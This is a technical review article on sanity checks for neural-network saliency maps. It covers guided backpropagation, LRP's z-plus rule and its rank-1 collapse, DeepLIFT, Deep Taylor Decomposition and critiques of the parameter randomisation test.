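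Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ImageNet photographs, multiplying each one by two random vectors and comparing the products. The image dominated the result even when the random vectors changed drastically. The effect is weaker in photographs than in digits because few pixels in a photograph are exactly zero. If brightness were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the gradients were Gaussian, the logarithms of the two maps' absolute scores would correlate at about 0.45.

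The digit's outline survives because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the image, so it isn't evidence that the network has learned the digit's shape. It also doesn't mean that the scores are wrong. Measured from a black baseline, a black pixel contributes nothing whatever the weights are, and the scores are still complete.

### Edges without training

Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the image, so its outlines need another explanation. Adebayo and colleagues look for one in a very small network. It slides a single 3 × 3 filter *w* over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up all the results. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the unit at position (*i*, *j*) is active and 0 otherwise. A pixel lies under the filter at nine positions, so the derivative of the output *l* with respect to that pixel has nine terms:

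$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}.$$

For a fixed filter, the gradient in this formula depends only on which of the nine units are active, not directly on the pixel's brightness, so it can take at most 2⁹ = 512 values. In an evenly lit area, the filter gives the same result at every position, so the nine units are all active or all inactive and the map is uniform. Near an edge, some units can be active and others inactive, which changes the gradient.

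A single row of pixels is enough to show this, with a filter that multiplies each pixel's left neighbour by 2, the pixel itself by −2 and its right neighbour by 1. The row continues unchanged at both ends.

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | −3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

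Only the unit at the first bright pixel is inactive. The gradient is 1 everywhere except at the three pixels under that unit, so the map marks the edge without any training. An edge shows up only if it switches some unit on or off, which with this filter requires the right side to be more than twice as bright as the left. A filter with only positive weights would keep every unit active and give a flat map.

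This derivation doesn't explain why guided backpropagation fails the test on a deep network when the plain gradient passes. In the small network, summing the ReLU outputs sends a signal of +1 back to every unit, so guided backpropagation has no negative signals to remove and its map is identical to the plain gradient. In a deep network with random weights, the signals have mixed signs, and the plain gradient is noisy even in flat areas of the image. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive signals, which makes it more like the small network. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that a similar principle may hold for stacked layers. The recovery theorem of Nie and colleagues does cover the difference between the two methods, and predicts that with many random filters the guided map shows the image itself.

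Because of these outlines, Adebayo and colleagues compare some saliency methods to an edge detector, which uses no trained network. In one experiment they set everything in a photograph except its edges to zero and computed the maps again. The guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps looked much the same. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an object's edges often coincide with what a viewer expects the network to use, so the viewer can easily mistake an edge map for an explanation.

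Comparing guided backpropagation to an edge detector is more useful as a warning to viewers than as a description of the method. An edge detector's output does not depend on the network's weights, whereas guided backpropagation maps lose parts of the background once the network is trained.

### A bug in the original code

The first version of the 2018 paper stated that guided backpropagation maps didn't change when the network's weights were randomised. Sixt and colleagues repeated the test on VGG-16 and got different results. They traced the disagreement to a bug in the original code that kept the guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps unchanged even when the early layers were random.

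Adebayo and colleagues published a correction with their code and updated the paper. They now say that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the weights of the higher layers, but that randomising the weights of the lower layers distorts the map. They also say that the map from a completely random network still looks very similar to the input, and that the paper's overall findings are unchanged.

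This last statement is too generous to the original claim. The paper's abstract still describes some methods as independent of the model, which isn't true of guided backpropagation, because its map depends on the early layers. Resembling the input is also different from resembling the original map, which lacks parts of the photograph. The correction doesn't mention another comparison in the paper, which used an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The paper claimed that this network's guided maps were virtually indistinguishable whether its weights were trained or completely random.

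Guided backpropagation is still insensitive to the later layers. Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer of VGG-16 and found that the maps stayed the same, which agrees with the earlier experiment on a partly trained VGG-16. This is a serious limitation. Suppose a programmer accidentally swaps the final-layer weights for "cat" and "dog", so that the network labels every cat a dog. The guided map for "cat" would hardly change, so the programmer could not detect the fault from it. The plain gradient for "cat", however, would become the old gradient for "dog".

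Even the corrected result doesn't hold for every network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the test to networks that locate and name the objects in a picture. One of these, EfficientDet-D0, has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation behaves like the plain gradient there, and its maps turned to noise when the weights were randomised.

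Some summaries also credit the 2018 paper with results it does not report. Sarpong and Commey say it showed that deconvolution fails, but the paper gives no result for DeconvNet. Sixt and colleagues later tested DeconvNet and found that it fails.

### Letting the classes compete for each pixel

One way to make a map more sensitive to the weights is to compare the maps for all classes. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, computed gradient-times-input maps of a handwritten 3 for several digit classes and found that the 3 was visible in every map. Many pixels counted in favour of more than one digit. They proposed treating each score as a vote and keeping a pixel only if the class being explained wins it.

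A pixel's scores for different classes are comparable because of completeness, which gradient times input satisfies exactly in a ReLU network without biases. With biases, completeness holds only approximately, and Gupta and Arora support this with a plot for one image on VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. The method keeps a pixel if its score for the class being explained is positive and higher than its score for every other class, or negative and lower than its score for every other class. It sets all other pixels to zero.

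In the three-pixel network, gradient times input gives "cat" the scores (6, −1, −4). If we add a class "dog" whose logit is filter A's value minus twice filter B's, its scores are (3, 1, −8). The competitive map for "cat" keeps the left pixel's score because 6 is higher than 3, and the middle pixel's score because −1 is lower than 1. It sets the right pixel's score to zero because that pixel counts even more strongly against "dog", so the map is (6, −1, 0).

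Gupta and Arora found that on VGG-19, gradient times input still showed the bird in a photo no matter which layer they randomised. The competitive version of the map went almost blank when any layer was randomised, even just the last. Adding competition to LRP on VGG-16 also made the bird much fainter under random weights, but didn't remove it completely. When they trained a network on shuffled MNIST labels, the digit showed in the ordinary map but not in the competitive one.

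The maps go blank because a random last layer gives no class an advantage at any pixel. Gupta and Arora say that with *k* classes, a pixel has a 1/*k* chance of surviving. Under their rule, a class can win a pixel with either the highest or the lowest score, so the chance is closer to 2/*k*. With 1,000 classes, about 300 of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 × 224 photograph would survive.

A trained network breaks this symmetry because its gradient for the predicted class lines up with the image more closely than its other gradients do. The dot product of that gradient and the image has to match a higher logit. In simulations, Gupta and Arora found that a substantial part of the predicted class's score remained after the competition. However, they simulated only one rival class, whereas each class on ImageNet has 999 rivals.

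Passing the test after this step doesn't show that a map is faithful, because competition can make even an edge detector pass. Suppose a map of the image's edges has no negative values, is scaled so that its pixels add up to 1, and is multiplied by each class's logit. The scores for each class then add up to its logit, as completeness requires, but the relative scores of the pixels don't depend on the network. If the trained network gives the predicted class a positive logit, that class wins every edge pixel and the map shows all the edges. Randomising the last layer leaves the same class with the highest or lowest of 1,000 logits in only about 2 of 1,000 trials. In all other cases it loses every pixel, so the map goes blank and passes the test, even though it never showed which pixels produced the logits.

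Comparing classes is still reasonable, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a pixel that raises all of them equally doesn't change the probabilities. But the winner-takes-all rule also discards useful pixels. If a pixel adds 6 to "cat", 6.1 to "lynx" and nothing to the other 998 classes, it disappears from the map for "cat", although it is strong evidence for "cat" over almost every other class. The method also needs a gradient for every class, whereas gradient times input needs only one.

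Gupta and Arora judged from examples that the trained network's competitive maps were comparable in quality to gradient times input. This is modest evidence that the competitive maps are better at showing what the network uses. They also called for tests that disrupt the network less.

### How researchers use the test now

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the parameter randomisation test as a measure of fidelity. It describes versions that randomise the whole network at once, one layer at a time, or successive layers from the top or the bottom. Another version averages results over noisy copies of the input. Sarpong and Commey call both 2018 tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative in practice.

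In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) designed an image classifier whose logit is a sum of contributions from separate patches, and they display those contributions as a map. When they randomised the final layer, the map's Pearson correlation with the original fell below 0.5, and randomising more layers made little further difference. They take this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. The classifier's design supports that claim better than the test does, because the patch contributions add up to the logit by construction.

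*LAYER* (2025), a medical study of low back pain, used the test to check its scores for different tissue layers. The scores were significantly smaller on average when the network had random weights, and the study concludes that the scores depend on what the network learned. But random weights can make every gradient smaller without changing which tissue ranks highest, so a smaller average is weak evidence about the ranking, which is what a doctor would read.

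*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports the test in an appendix, illustrated with a photograph of a sea lion. As the weights of VGG-16 were randomised from the top layer down, the animal's overall shape disappeared from the map before its edges did. The paper attributes this to the early layers, which kept their trained weights the longest, and concludes that its method doesn't rely on edges in the image. Only the last stages, when the early layers are randomised too, bear on that conclusion. Until then, a map that merely passed on the edges found by those layers would also have kept them.

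The choice of similarity measure is itself a problem. Padmanabhan and colleagues had already found that an older object detector, Faster R-CNN, produced checkerboard patterns in its guided maps when its weights were random. SSIM stayed high because the patterns resembled each other, even though the highlighted area had moved. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports rank correlation and HOG similarity instead of SSIM, on the grounds that structure from the input can keep SSIM high after randomisation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses SSIM after randomising the last three layers of VGG-16, but treats the test only as a complementary diagnostic because of its known shortcomings.

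*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows that similarity measures can give conflicting results about whether a map survives randomisation. The paper tests a classifier for medical images that produces its own map. After full randomisation, the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which would normally count as a clear failure. Yet the rank correlation between patches was negative, and the top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, where chance would give 0.10. The cosine stayed high because both maps were smooth and had no negative values, so they shared a large uniform component.

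## Relevance rules that lose the information of the later layers

Sixt and colleagues gave VGG-16 a photograph and computed one LRP map for "Persian cat" and another for "King Charles spaniel". They used the z-plus rule, which distributes relevance using only positive contributions. After scaling both maps to between 0 and 1, they measured a difference of 0.000371 between them.

Three related methods are almost as insensitive to the class and to the weights of the last layers. Excitation Backprop, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016), treats relevance as the probability that a neuron is selected from among the inputs of the neuron above it. Only inputs with non-negative weights can be selected, which makes the method equivalent to the z-plus rule. Deep Taylor Decomposition derives its rules from a Taylor expansion of each layer, which gives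 the z-plus rule for every layer that follows a ReLU. PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by a value estimated from the data before passing relevance down.

### A chain of non-negative matrices

Under the z-plus rule, unit *j* gives unit *i* a fixed fraction of its relevance. These fractions form a matrix for each layer:

$$(Z_l)_{ij}=\frac{z_{ji}^{+}}{\sum_{i'}z_{ji'}^{+}}.$$

No entry is negative, and each column adds up to 1 because unit *j* gives away everything it has (leaving biases aside). The map for class *c* is the product

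$$r_0=Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n\,r_n,$$

where $r_n$ contains the logit of class *c* and zeros for all other classes. The image affects the matrices through the activations, but the choice of class affects only $r_n$.

Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix, with rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). Class A starts with all its relevance on the left unit, and class B starts with all of its on the right.

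| Multiplications | Relevance for class A | Relevance for class B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (0.519, 0.481) | (0.481, 0.519) | 0.997 |

Each multiplication keeps the total at 1 and reduces the difference between the two units to a third. After three layers, a viewer would struggle to tell the maps apart.

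Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens under fairly general conditions. Let $A_1, A_2, \ldots$ be non-negative matrices of limited size that approach a limit. If the limit has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns, then the product $A_1A_2\cdots A_n$ converges to a rank-1 matrix $c\gamma^T$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are vectors.

The proof tracks the largest angle between any two columns of the product. The columns of $A_1$ have no negative entries, so they span a cone inside the positive part of the space. Every column of $A_1A_2$ is a mixture of the columns of $A_1$ with non-negative weights, so it lies inside that cone, and the largest angle cannot grow. If the angle stopped shrinking before it reached zero, the limit would contain one of the excluded kinds of column, which is a contradiction.

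Since $A_1$ is the layer nearest the pixels, the early layers determine where the cone lies. Later layers can only affect the direction within it, and the range of possible directions shrinks as layers are added.

A rank-1 product multiplied by any vector *v* gives

$$c\gamma^Tv=(\gamma\cdot v)\,c.$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so *v* can change the scale or the sign of the map but not the picture *c*. For the z-plus rule, that number is the logit, because the columns add up to 1. Each class therefore receives the same picture multiplied by its own logit, much like the edge map that passed Gupta and Arora's competition. Relevance still adds up exactly to the logit, so conservation does not prevent this failure. Rescaling the map for display removes the scale, so *v* can then change only the sign, which sometimes flipped when Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer.

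A network has a finite number of layers, so the theorem alone doesn't establish how close its maps come to this limit. A single convolutional layer also doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions, because two units far apart in an image share no inputs and their columns are therefore at right angles. Their relevance begins to mix only after several convolutions have spread it over overlapping areas. With filters that cover a single position, it never mixes between positions. Sixt and colleagues therefore expect convergence across the whole image to be slower in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones.

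### Measuring the collapse

Sixt and colleagues ran their experiments on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They used 200 validation images.

The random-logit test compares the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM between the two was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. The parameter randomisation test divided the methods into the same two groups. Some maps still had an SSIM close to 1 after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers.

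These tests show that the later layers hardly matter, but not where their influence disappears. To locate that point, Sixt and colleagues introduced cosine similarity convergence (CSC). They replace the relevance at a chosen layer with a random vector, propagate it towards the input by the method's usual rule, and repeat this with a second random vector. At each layer along the way, they compute the cosine similarity between the two results. If the chain of matrices has reached rank 1, both results lie along the same line. They used five random vectors per image, which gave 1,000 paths per method.

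The cosine rose to at least 0.99 by the lower layers for nearly every modified method. DeepLIFT (explained below) and the plain form of LRP that equals gradient times input did not converge. The z-plus rule was among the fastest to converge, with a median cosine above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network, an angle of less than a tenth of a degree. PatternAttribution converged more slowly.

In convolutional layers, CSC compares the channels at each position separately. A value of 1 at every position means that the mixture of channels is fixed everywhere, but one position could still receive more relevance than another. CSC can therefore miss class information in the coarse layout of a map. The random-logit test can detect this information because it compares whole maps, so the two results together are much stronger evidence than either one alone.

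For PatternAttribution, the evidence is entirely empirical. Because its matrices contain negative entries, Sixt and colleagues could not prove that the product of these matrices must converge. They looked at singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions. If one direction is stretched much more than the rest, and the next layer stretches it again, the product approaches rank 1. In VGG-16, the largest singular value was larger relative to the others in PatternAttribution's matrices than in the plain weights, and some neighbouring layers reinforced each other in this way. They examined only one set of estimated patterns, so the result may not hold for every network.

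### Why signed matrices stay apart

Negative entries alone don't prevent a collapse. Making the off-diagonal entries of the two-unit matrix negative gives it the rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). The cosines between the two maps after one, two and three steps are then −0.8, −0.976 and −0.997, so the maps become the same picture with opposite signs, just as quickly as before. Long products of random signed matrices generally collapse too, which leaves open why the plain gradient, also a product of signed matrices, doesn't collapse within 16 or 50 layers.

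The width of the layers probably gives the answer. Suppose a matrix with *N* rows of independent, zero-mean Gaussian weights multiplies two vectors whose cosine is *c*. Each row produces a pair of numbers with correlation *c*. The cosine of the two resulting vectors is therefore an estimate of *c* from *N* samples, with a typical error of about $(1-c^2)/\sqrt{N}$, and is as likely to fall below *c* as to rise above it.

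With *N* = 512, one multiplication changes a cosine of zero by about 0.04 in either direction. Sixteen multiplications change it by only about 0.18, because independent errors partly cancel. A full collapse would take a number of layers comparable to the width.

If every weight is replaced by its absolute value, two vectors that each start on a different single unit have a cosine of about 0.64 after one multiplication and 0.9994 after two. Because the weights now have a positive mean, every unit receives a large contribution that depends only on the sum of the incoming vector's entries. In a wide layer, this shared contribution is much larger than the differences between the two vectors. Greater width therefore makes positive chains collapse faster, although it slows the collapse of signed chains.

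Sixt and colleagues ran simulations that fit this account. They multiplied random matrices with the shapes of VGG-16's layers and found that when the matrices were non-negative, the columns of the product approached a single direction exponentially fast, even when half the entries were zero. After seven multiplications, the columns' directions differed only by rounding error.

Trained weights are not independent draws, and a trained network could in principle stretch the same direction in every layer. When Sixt and colleagues combined neighbouring layers of VGG-16, the gap between the largest and second-largest singular values of its plain weights shrank, which suggests that the layers don't reinforce one another's main directions. This evidence comes from one network and doesn't show how much deeper or narrower a network could be before its gradients collapsed too.

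### DeepLIFT and its ablation

DeepLIFT replaces derivatives with finite differences. It compares each activation with its value for a reference input, such as a black or blurred image, and explains the change in the logit by the changes in the units below. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, and its rule for linear layers lets them influence each other:

$$r_l^{+}=M_{>0}\odot\left(W^{+T}r_{l+1}^{+}+W^{-T}r_{l+1}^{-}\right).$$

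Here $W^+$ and $W^-$ hold the positive and negative weights, and $M_{>0}$ selects the units that rose above their reference value. The negative relevance $r^-$ has a matching rule. The weights in $W^-$ carry relevance from one stream to the other, so a single matrix for both streams would contain negative entries. The theorem does not apply to such a matrix, and in the experiments DeepLIFT did not converge.

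To test this explanation, Sixt and colleagues built an ablated version without the exchange. Positive relevance passed only through $W^+$ and negative relevance only through $W^-$. The positive stream is then a non-negative chain. In the negative stream, the product of any two matrices without positive entries has no negative ones, so that stream behaves like a non-negative chain as well. The ablated version did converge, and it was one of the fastest to do so. (On ResNet-50, numerical errors drove its cosine to zero in the earliest layers.)

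*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* criticises earlier theories for describing known behaviours but not predicting new ones. The ablation is a good answer to that criticism, because the theory predicted how a method nobody had used would fail.

### Repairs

LRP's developers had noticed some of these problems early. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) advise using few fully connected layers, so that relevance keeps its connection to the class. They also describe the alpha-beta rule, which weights positive contributions by α and negative ones by β, with α − β = 1. The setting α = 2, β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, while α = 1, β = 0 (the z-plus rule) was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Some of that stability may have come from the collapse, since a map that doesn't depend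 on the later layers has fewer ways to vary.

Letting more negative relevance through helps only when α and β are high. Sixt and colleagues found that the rule still converges with α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, VGG-16 converged less strongly but its maps became noisier, and ResNet-50 still converged considerably.

According to *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021), the gamma rule adds γ times the positive part of each weight to the weight before sharing out relevance. Suppose a unit has inputs (3, 2) and weights (2, −1), so its value is 4, and its relevance is also 4. With γ = 0, the inputs receive (6, −2), as in gradient times input. With γ = 1, they receive (4.8, −0.8), and as γ grows, the shares approach the z-plus result, (4, 0). The same paper recommends a larger γ in lower layers because it makes the explanations more robust, but a larger γ also brings those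 layers closer to the z-plus rule, which collapses.

Composite LRP uses the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, its maps change when the weights are randomized. Sixt and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between relevance vectors and found that the vectors didn't converge in the fully connected layers, but began to converge as soon as they reached the convolutional ones. The fully connected layers can therefore make a region of the map brighter or darker, but they can't change which details appear within it. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) note that a final convolutional output of 8 × 8 positions can scale the map on an 8 × 8 grid.

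That may be enough for a viewer who only needs to know which of two animals the network used. It fails on ResNet-50, where an averaging layer sends the same vector to every position of a 7 × 7 grid. A few 3 × 3 filters then cover most of the grid, so relevance mixes across the whole image and the global convergence returns.

Contrastive methods subtract what the classes have in common. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, compute one map for the class and one for its opposite, scale both to the same total, subtract the second from the first and keep the positive part. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) calls this opposite a "dual virtual concept" and reports better explanations than with ordinary LRP. In the two-unit example, the subtraction after three layers leaves (0.037, 0)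 for class A, and rescaling this map makes the left unit appear at full brightness.

Contrastive Excitation Backprop does the subtraction earlier, in the last fully connected layer. It takes the relevance that the class passes down and subtracts what the class would pass down if its weights had the opposite signs. *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017) explains this as cancelling the neurons that win in both cases.

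Sixt and colleagues accept that both methods are more sensitive to the class, but say that neither solves the underlying problem. They predict that adding more fully connected layers would make the contrastive Excitation Backprop maps insensitive again. This prediction does not follow from the theorem alone. Two signals with the same total differ by a vector whose entries add up to zero, and the shared picture *c* cancels out of that difference. If the weights resemble random draws, the remainder passes through a chain that is effectively signed, which can keep the classes apart.

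The remainder shrinks at every layer relative to the shared picture. In the simulation with seven multiplications, it had fallen to the level of rounding error, and rescaling a difference that small would only display the errors. It would be sensible to check the size of the unscaled difference before relying on a contrastive map.

### The developers' replies

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, argue that we should expect similar maps for different classes, because an image classifier detects the same features whichever class is being explained, and only its final linear layer combines them into separate scores. They consider class sensitivity a somewhat overstated goal for ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

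This is a reasonable defence of maps that highlight the same regions, but it doesn't justify ignoring the final layer. That layer gives each feature a different weight for each class, so a feature that supports "cat" may count against "dog". Gradient times input on the same network reflects these differences. The defence also leaves out the other fully connected layers and the later convolutional layers, which help determine what the features are.

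Arras and colleagues tested the methods on a task where the relevant object is known. A network is given computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects and answers questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. For those of the 39,761 simple questions that the network answered correctly, they measured what share of each map's relevance fell on the object the question was about.

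| Method | Average share on the target object |
|---|---|
| LRP, z-plus rule with a special rule for the pixels | 0.85 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 |

They had tuned every method, including LRP, on the same benchmark, and LRP's composite rules did no better than the z-plus rule. These results seem hard to reconcile with the collapse. According to Sixt and Landgraf, a later version of the study suggested that the collapse might matter mainly in very deep networks.

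Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly. They compared 1,000 z-plus maps for the correct answer with maps for a wrong answer and maps for a different question. The relevance moved to other objects when the question changed, but the maps for the correct and wrong answers looked the same.

The design of the network explains both results. It attaches a numerical summary of the question to every pair of positions in the output of the convolutional layers. The question therefore affects the activations early in the network, and positions that match it respond more strongly. The z-plus rule can follow those activations down to the right object without information from the layers that determine whether the answer is "cube" or "sphere".

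The benchmark therefore supports using z-plus maps to find which object the network examined, but not to explain why the network gave one answer rather than another, because the target objects depend on the question and not on the answer the map is meant to explain.

LRP's developers replied again in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). They report that LRP clearly outperforms the plain gradient in tests that blur the highest-scoring regions and measure how far the prediction falls. They also argue that a faithful map should stay blank wherever the early layers don't respond, even when the later layers are random. This argument doesn't explain why the bright regions should keep the same relative scores for every class, as a rank-1 product implies.

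### What Deep Taylor Decomposition permits

People trusted LRP partly because Deep Taylor Decomposition seemed to derive LRP's rules from a theorem. The method treats each unit's relevance as a function of the layer below and expands it around a "root point", an input at which the unit's relevance is zero. Each input's share is its distance from the root point multiplied by the derivative.

The result depends on the root point chosen. The unit with inputs (3, 2) and weights (2, −1) outputs zero everywhere on the line 2x₁ = x₂, and different root points on this line give at least three rules.

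| Rule | Root point | Relevance of the two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | (6, −2) |
| z-plus | (1, 2) | (4, 0) |
| w-squared, the nearest root point | (1.4, 2.8) | (3.2, 0.8) |

All three results add up to 4, but according to one the second input lowered the unit, according to another it had no effect, and according to the third it raised the unit. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that there is no principled way to choose between such rules. The developers had suggested choosing by the range of values the inputs can take, but this still leaves many possible root points.

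The problem gets worse with several layers. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input space, and a first-order Taylor expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that applying the expansion layer by layer can't enlarge these regions. When they tested 1,000 inputs to a small random network with three layers, every rule they tried placed some root points in a different region from the input. This shows that the rules don't guarantee valid root points, but because the network was untrained, it is weak evidence of how often they fail in practice.

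They also show that when the root points are valid and each layer's root point stays constant under small changes to the input, the whole procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the root point. With a root point at zero, this is gradient times input, the noisy method that Deep Taylor Decomposition was meant to improve on. If the root points vary with the input, their derivatives enter the formula, and one can choose them to produce any map.

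The z-plus rule is thus one of many that the theory would allow, so deriving a rule from Deep Taylor Decomposition is no evidence that the rule is faithful. This doesn't show that the z-plus maps are wrong, and the benchmark results don't depend on the theory.

### Relevance rules for transformers

Recent work on LRP has largely moved to transformers, the networks behind current language models. Each token (a word, part of a word or image patch) collects information from other tokens through attention. The network compares a "query" from one token with "keys" from the others, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and uses these weights to average the tokens' "value" vectors. Attention therefore multiplies weights by values, both of which depend on the input, and normalisation layers divide by another input-dependent quantity. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer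 Language Models* (2025) explains that LRP needs new rules for both operations. Early versions of LRP for transformers also left out the MLP blocks, the ordinary layers between the attention steps.

The main choice is whether relevance should flow into the attention weights. *Playing the network backward* describes two methods, conservative propagation and DAVE, that hold the attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed and send relevance only through the values. A third, AttnLRP, also sends it through the softmax to the queries and keys. With fixed weights, a map can show which tokens supplied the content but not which ones caused the network to attend to them. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares the results of both approaches with the effect of removing one input at a time. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that existing rules also neglect information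 about each token's position.

The theory behind LRP rules has changed less than the rules themselves. *Revisiting LRP* says that researchers often derive LRP rules from Deep Taylor Decomposition. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) presents the same derivation for the AttnLRP rules it applies to models that process both text and images. Sixt and Landgraf's objection applies to these derivations too, so the rules need support from experiments.

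The rank-1 theorem is less of a threat here, because many of these methods use the epsilon rule, which keeps negative contributions. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes its version as the input multiplied by a gradient with modified rules for attention and normalisation:

$$R(x)=x\odot\widetilde{\nabla}_x z.$$

*RelP* (2025) uses LRP rules to find which internal components of a language model carry out a task. A rule that is insensitive to the later layers would do more harm there than in explaining an image, because it could assign a component similar importance regardless of the output being studied.

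Attention weights are non-negative and add up to 1 for each token, like the fractions in the z-plus rule, so repeated attention could still blur the differences between tokens. The value weights include positive and negative values, and skip connections pass an unchanged copy of each token to the next layer, which should slow any collapse. Sixt and colleagues measured convergence only in convolutional networks, but their cosine test requires only two random relevance vectors and a backward pass, so it would also work on a transformer.

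## Is the randomisation test itself sound?

Much of the case against guided backpropagation and the z-plus rule rests on the parameter randomisation test. Between 2018 and 2024, several groups argued that the test can fail a reasonable map or pass a useless one. They accepted that an explanation of a network should depend on its weights, but doubted that a similarity score between two maps measures that dependence well.

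### Signs and black pixels

The first objection came before the best-known version of the test. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), reported that trained and random networks produce similar explanations. In a short reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the designers of Integrated Gradients, attributed the result for their method to two choices in the analysis.

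One choice was to take absolute values before comparing the maps. The other was to include the black pixels, which score zero for every network and make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. Sundararajan and Taly showed that two random positive vectors have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half their entries are zero in the same places.

They then randomised a small MNIST network from the output layer down and compared the maps of 50 digits in three ways.

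| Scores compared | Rank correlation with the original map |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Stays near 1 |
| Absolute values, only pixels that are not black | Falls to about 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | Falls to 0 |

The remaining 0.4 comes from the image. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied a digit image by each of two random vectors, the correlation between the products averaged 0.424. Apart from this shared factor, the maps of the trained and random networks had no measurable similarity.

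They also displayed positive and negative scores separately. The trained network's maps highlighted whole strokes of a digit, while the random network's maps broke the strokes into pieces. The sum of the scores also fell towards zero, but this is weaker evidence that the map reflects what the network has learned. The random weights had a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a layer with 1,000 inputs would produce values about a third as large as its inputs, and the logits would shrink even if the trained network had learned nothing.

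Adebayo and colleagues responded in their later paper by reporting the rank correlation both with and without signs. Both results are correct, because the scores change but a map of their absolute values looks nearly the same. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that some measures in the original study separated maps that looked very similar. Sundararajan and Taly agree that researchers need to find out how viewers read these maps. They tested one method on one dataset and claim only that the evidence against Integrated Gradients was insufficient, not that the method is trustworthy.

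### One object in the picture

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that on MNIST the maps for a trained and a random network may look alike even if the saliency method works perfectly. Each image contains only a digit. The trained network uses the digit, so a good map highlights it, but a random network also responds to it because the image contains nothing else. ImageNet has a milder version of the same problem, since many of its photographs show a single centred object.

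To avoid this, they designed tasks in which a correct map should look different from a random network's map. For the first task, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. This network's guided backpropagation map differed clearly from a random network's, even when the input was a whole digit.

For the second, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify which shape, if any, had been added and another to identify the digit, both to 99% accuracy. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the network trained on shapes and the digit for the network trained on digits.

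The third task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon. One photograph came from a group of five classes that determined the label, and the other from a group that had no effect on it. Yona and Greenfeld fine-tuned a ResNet-18 until it labelled about 77% of the pairs correctly. Both methods then highlighted only the photograph that determined the label. They highlighted both photographs when applied to a random network or to the ImageNet network before fine-tuning.

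Yona and Greenfeld describe the problem as confounding, because the task influences both the trained weights and the test images. That term doesn't quite fit, since the experimenter decides whether a network gets trained or random weights, and comparing the two on the same image gives a valid estimate of the effect for that task. The difficulty is in generalising to other tasks. If the maps differ on even one task, the method depends on the weights, but agreement on one task doesn't rule out such dependence.

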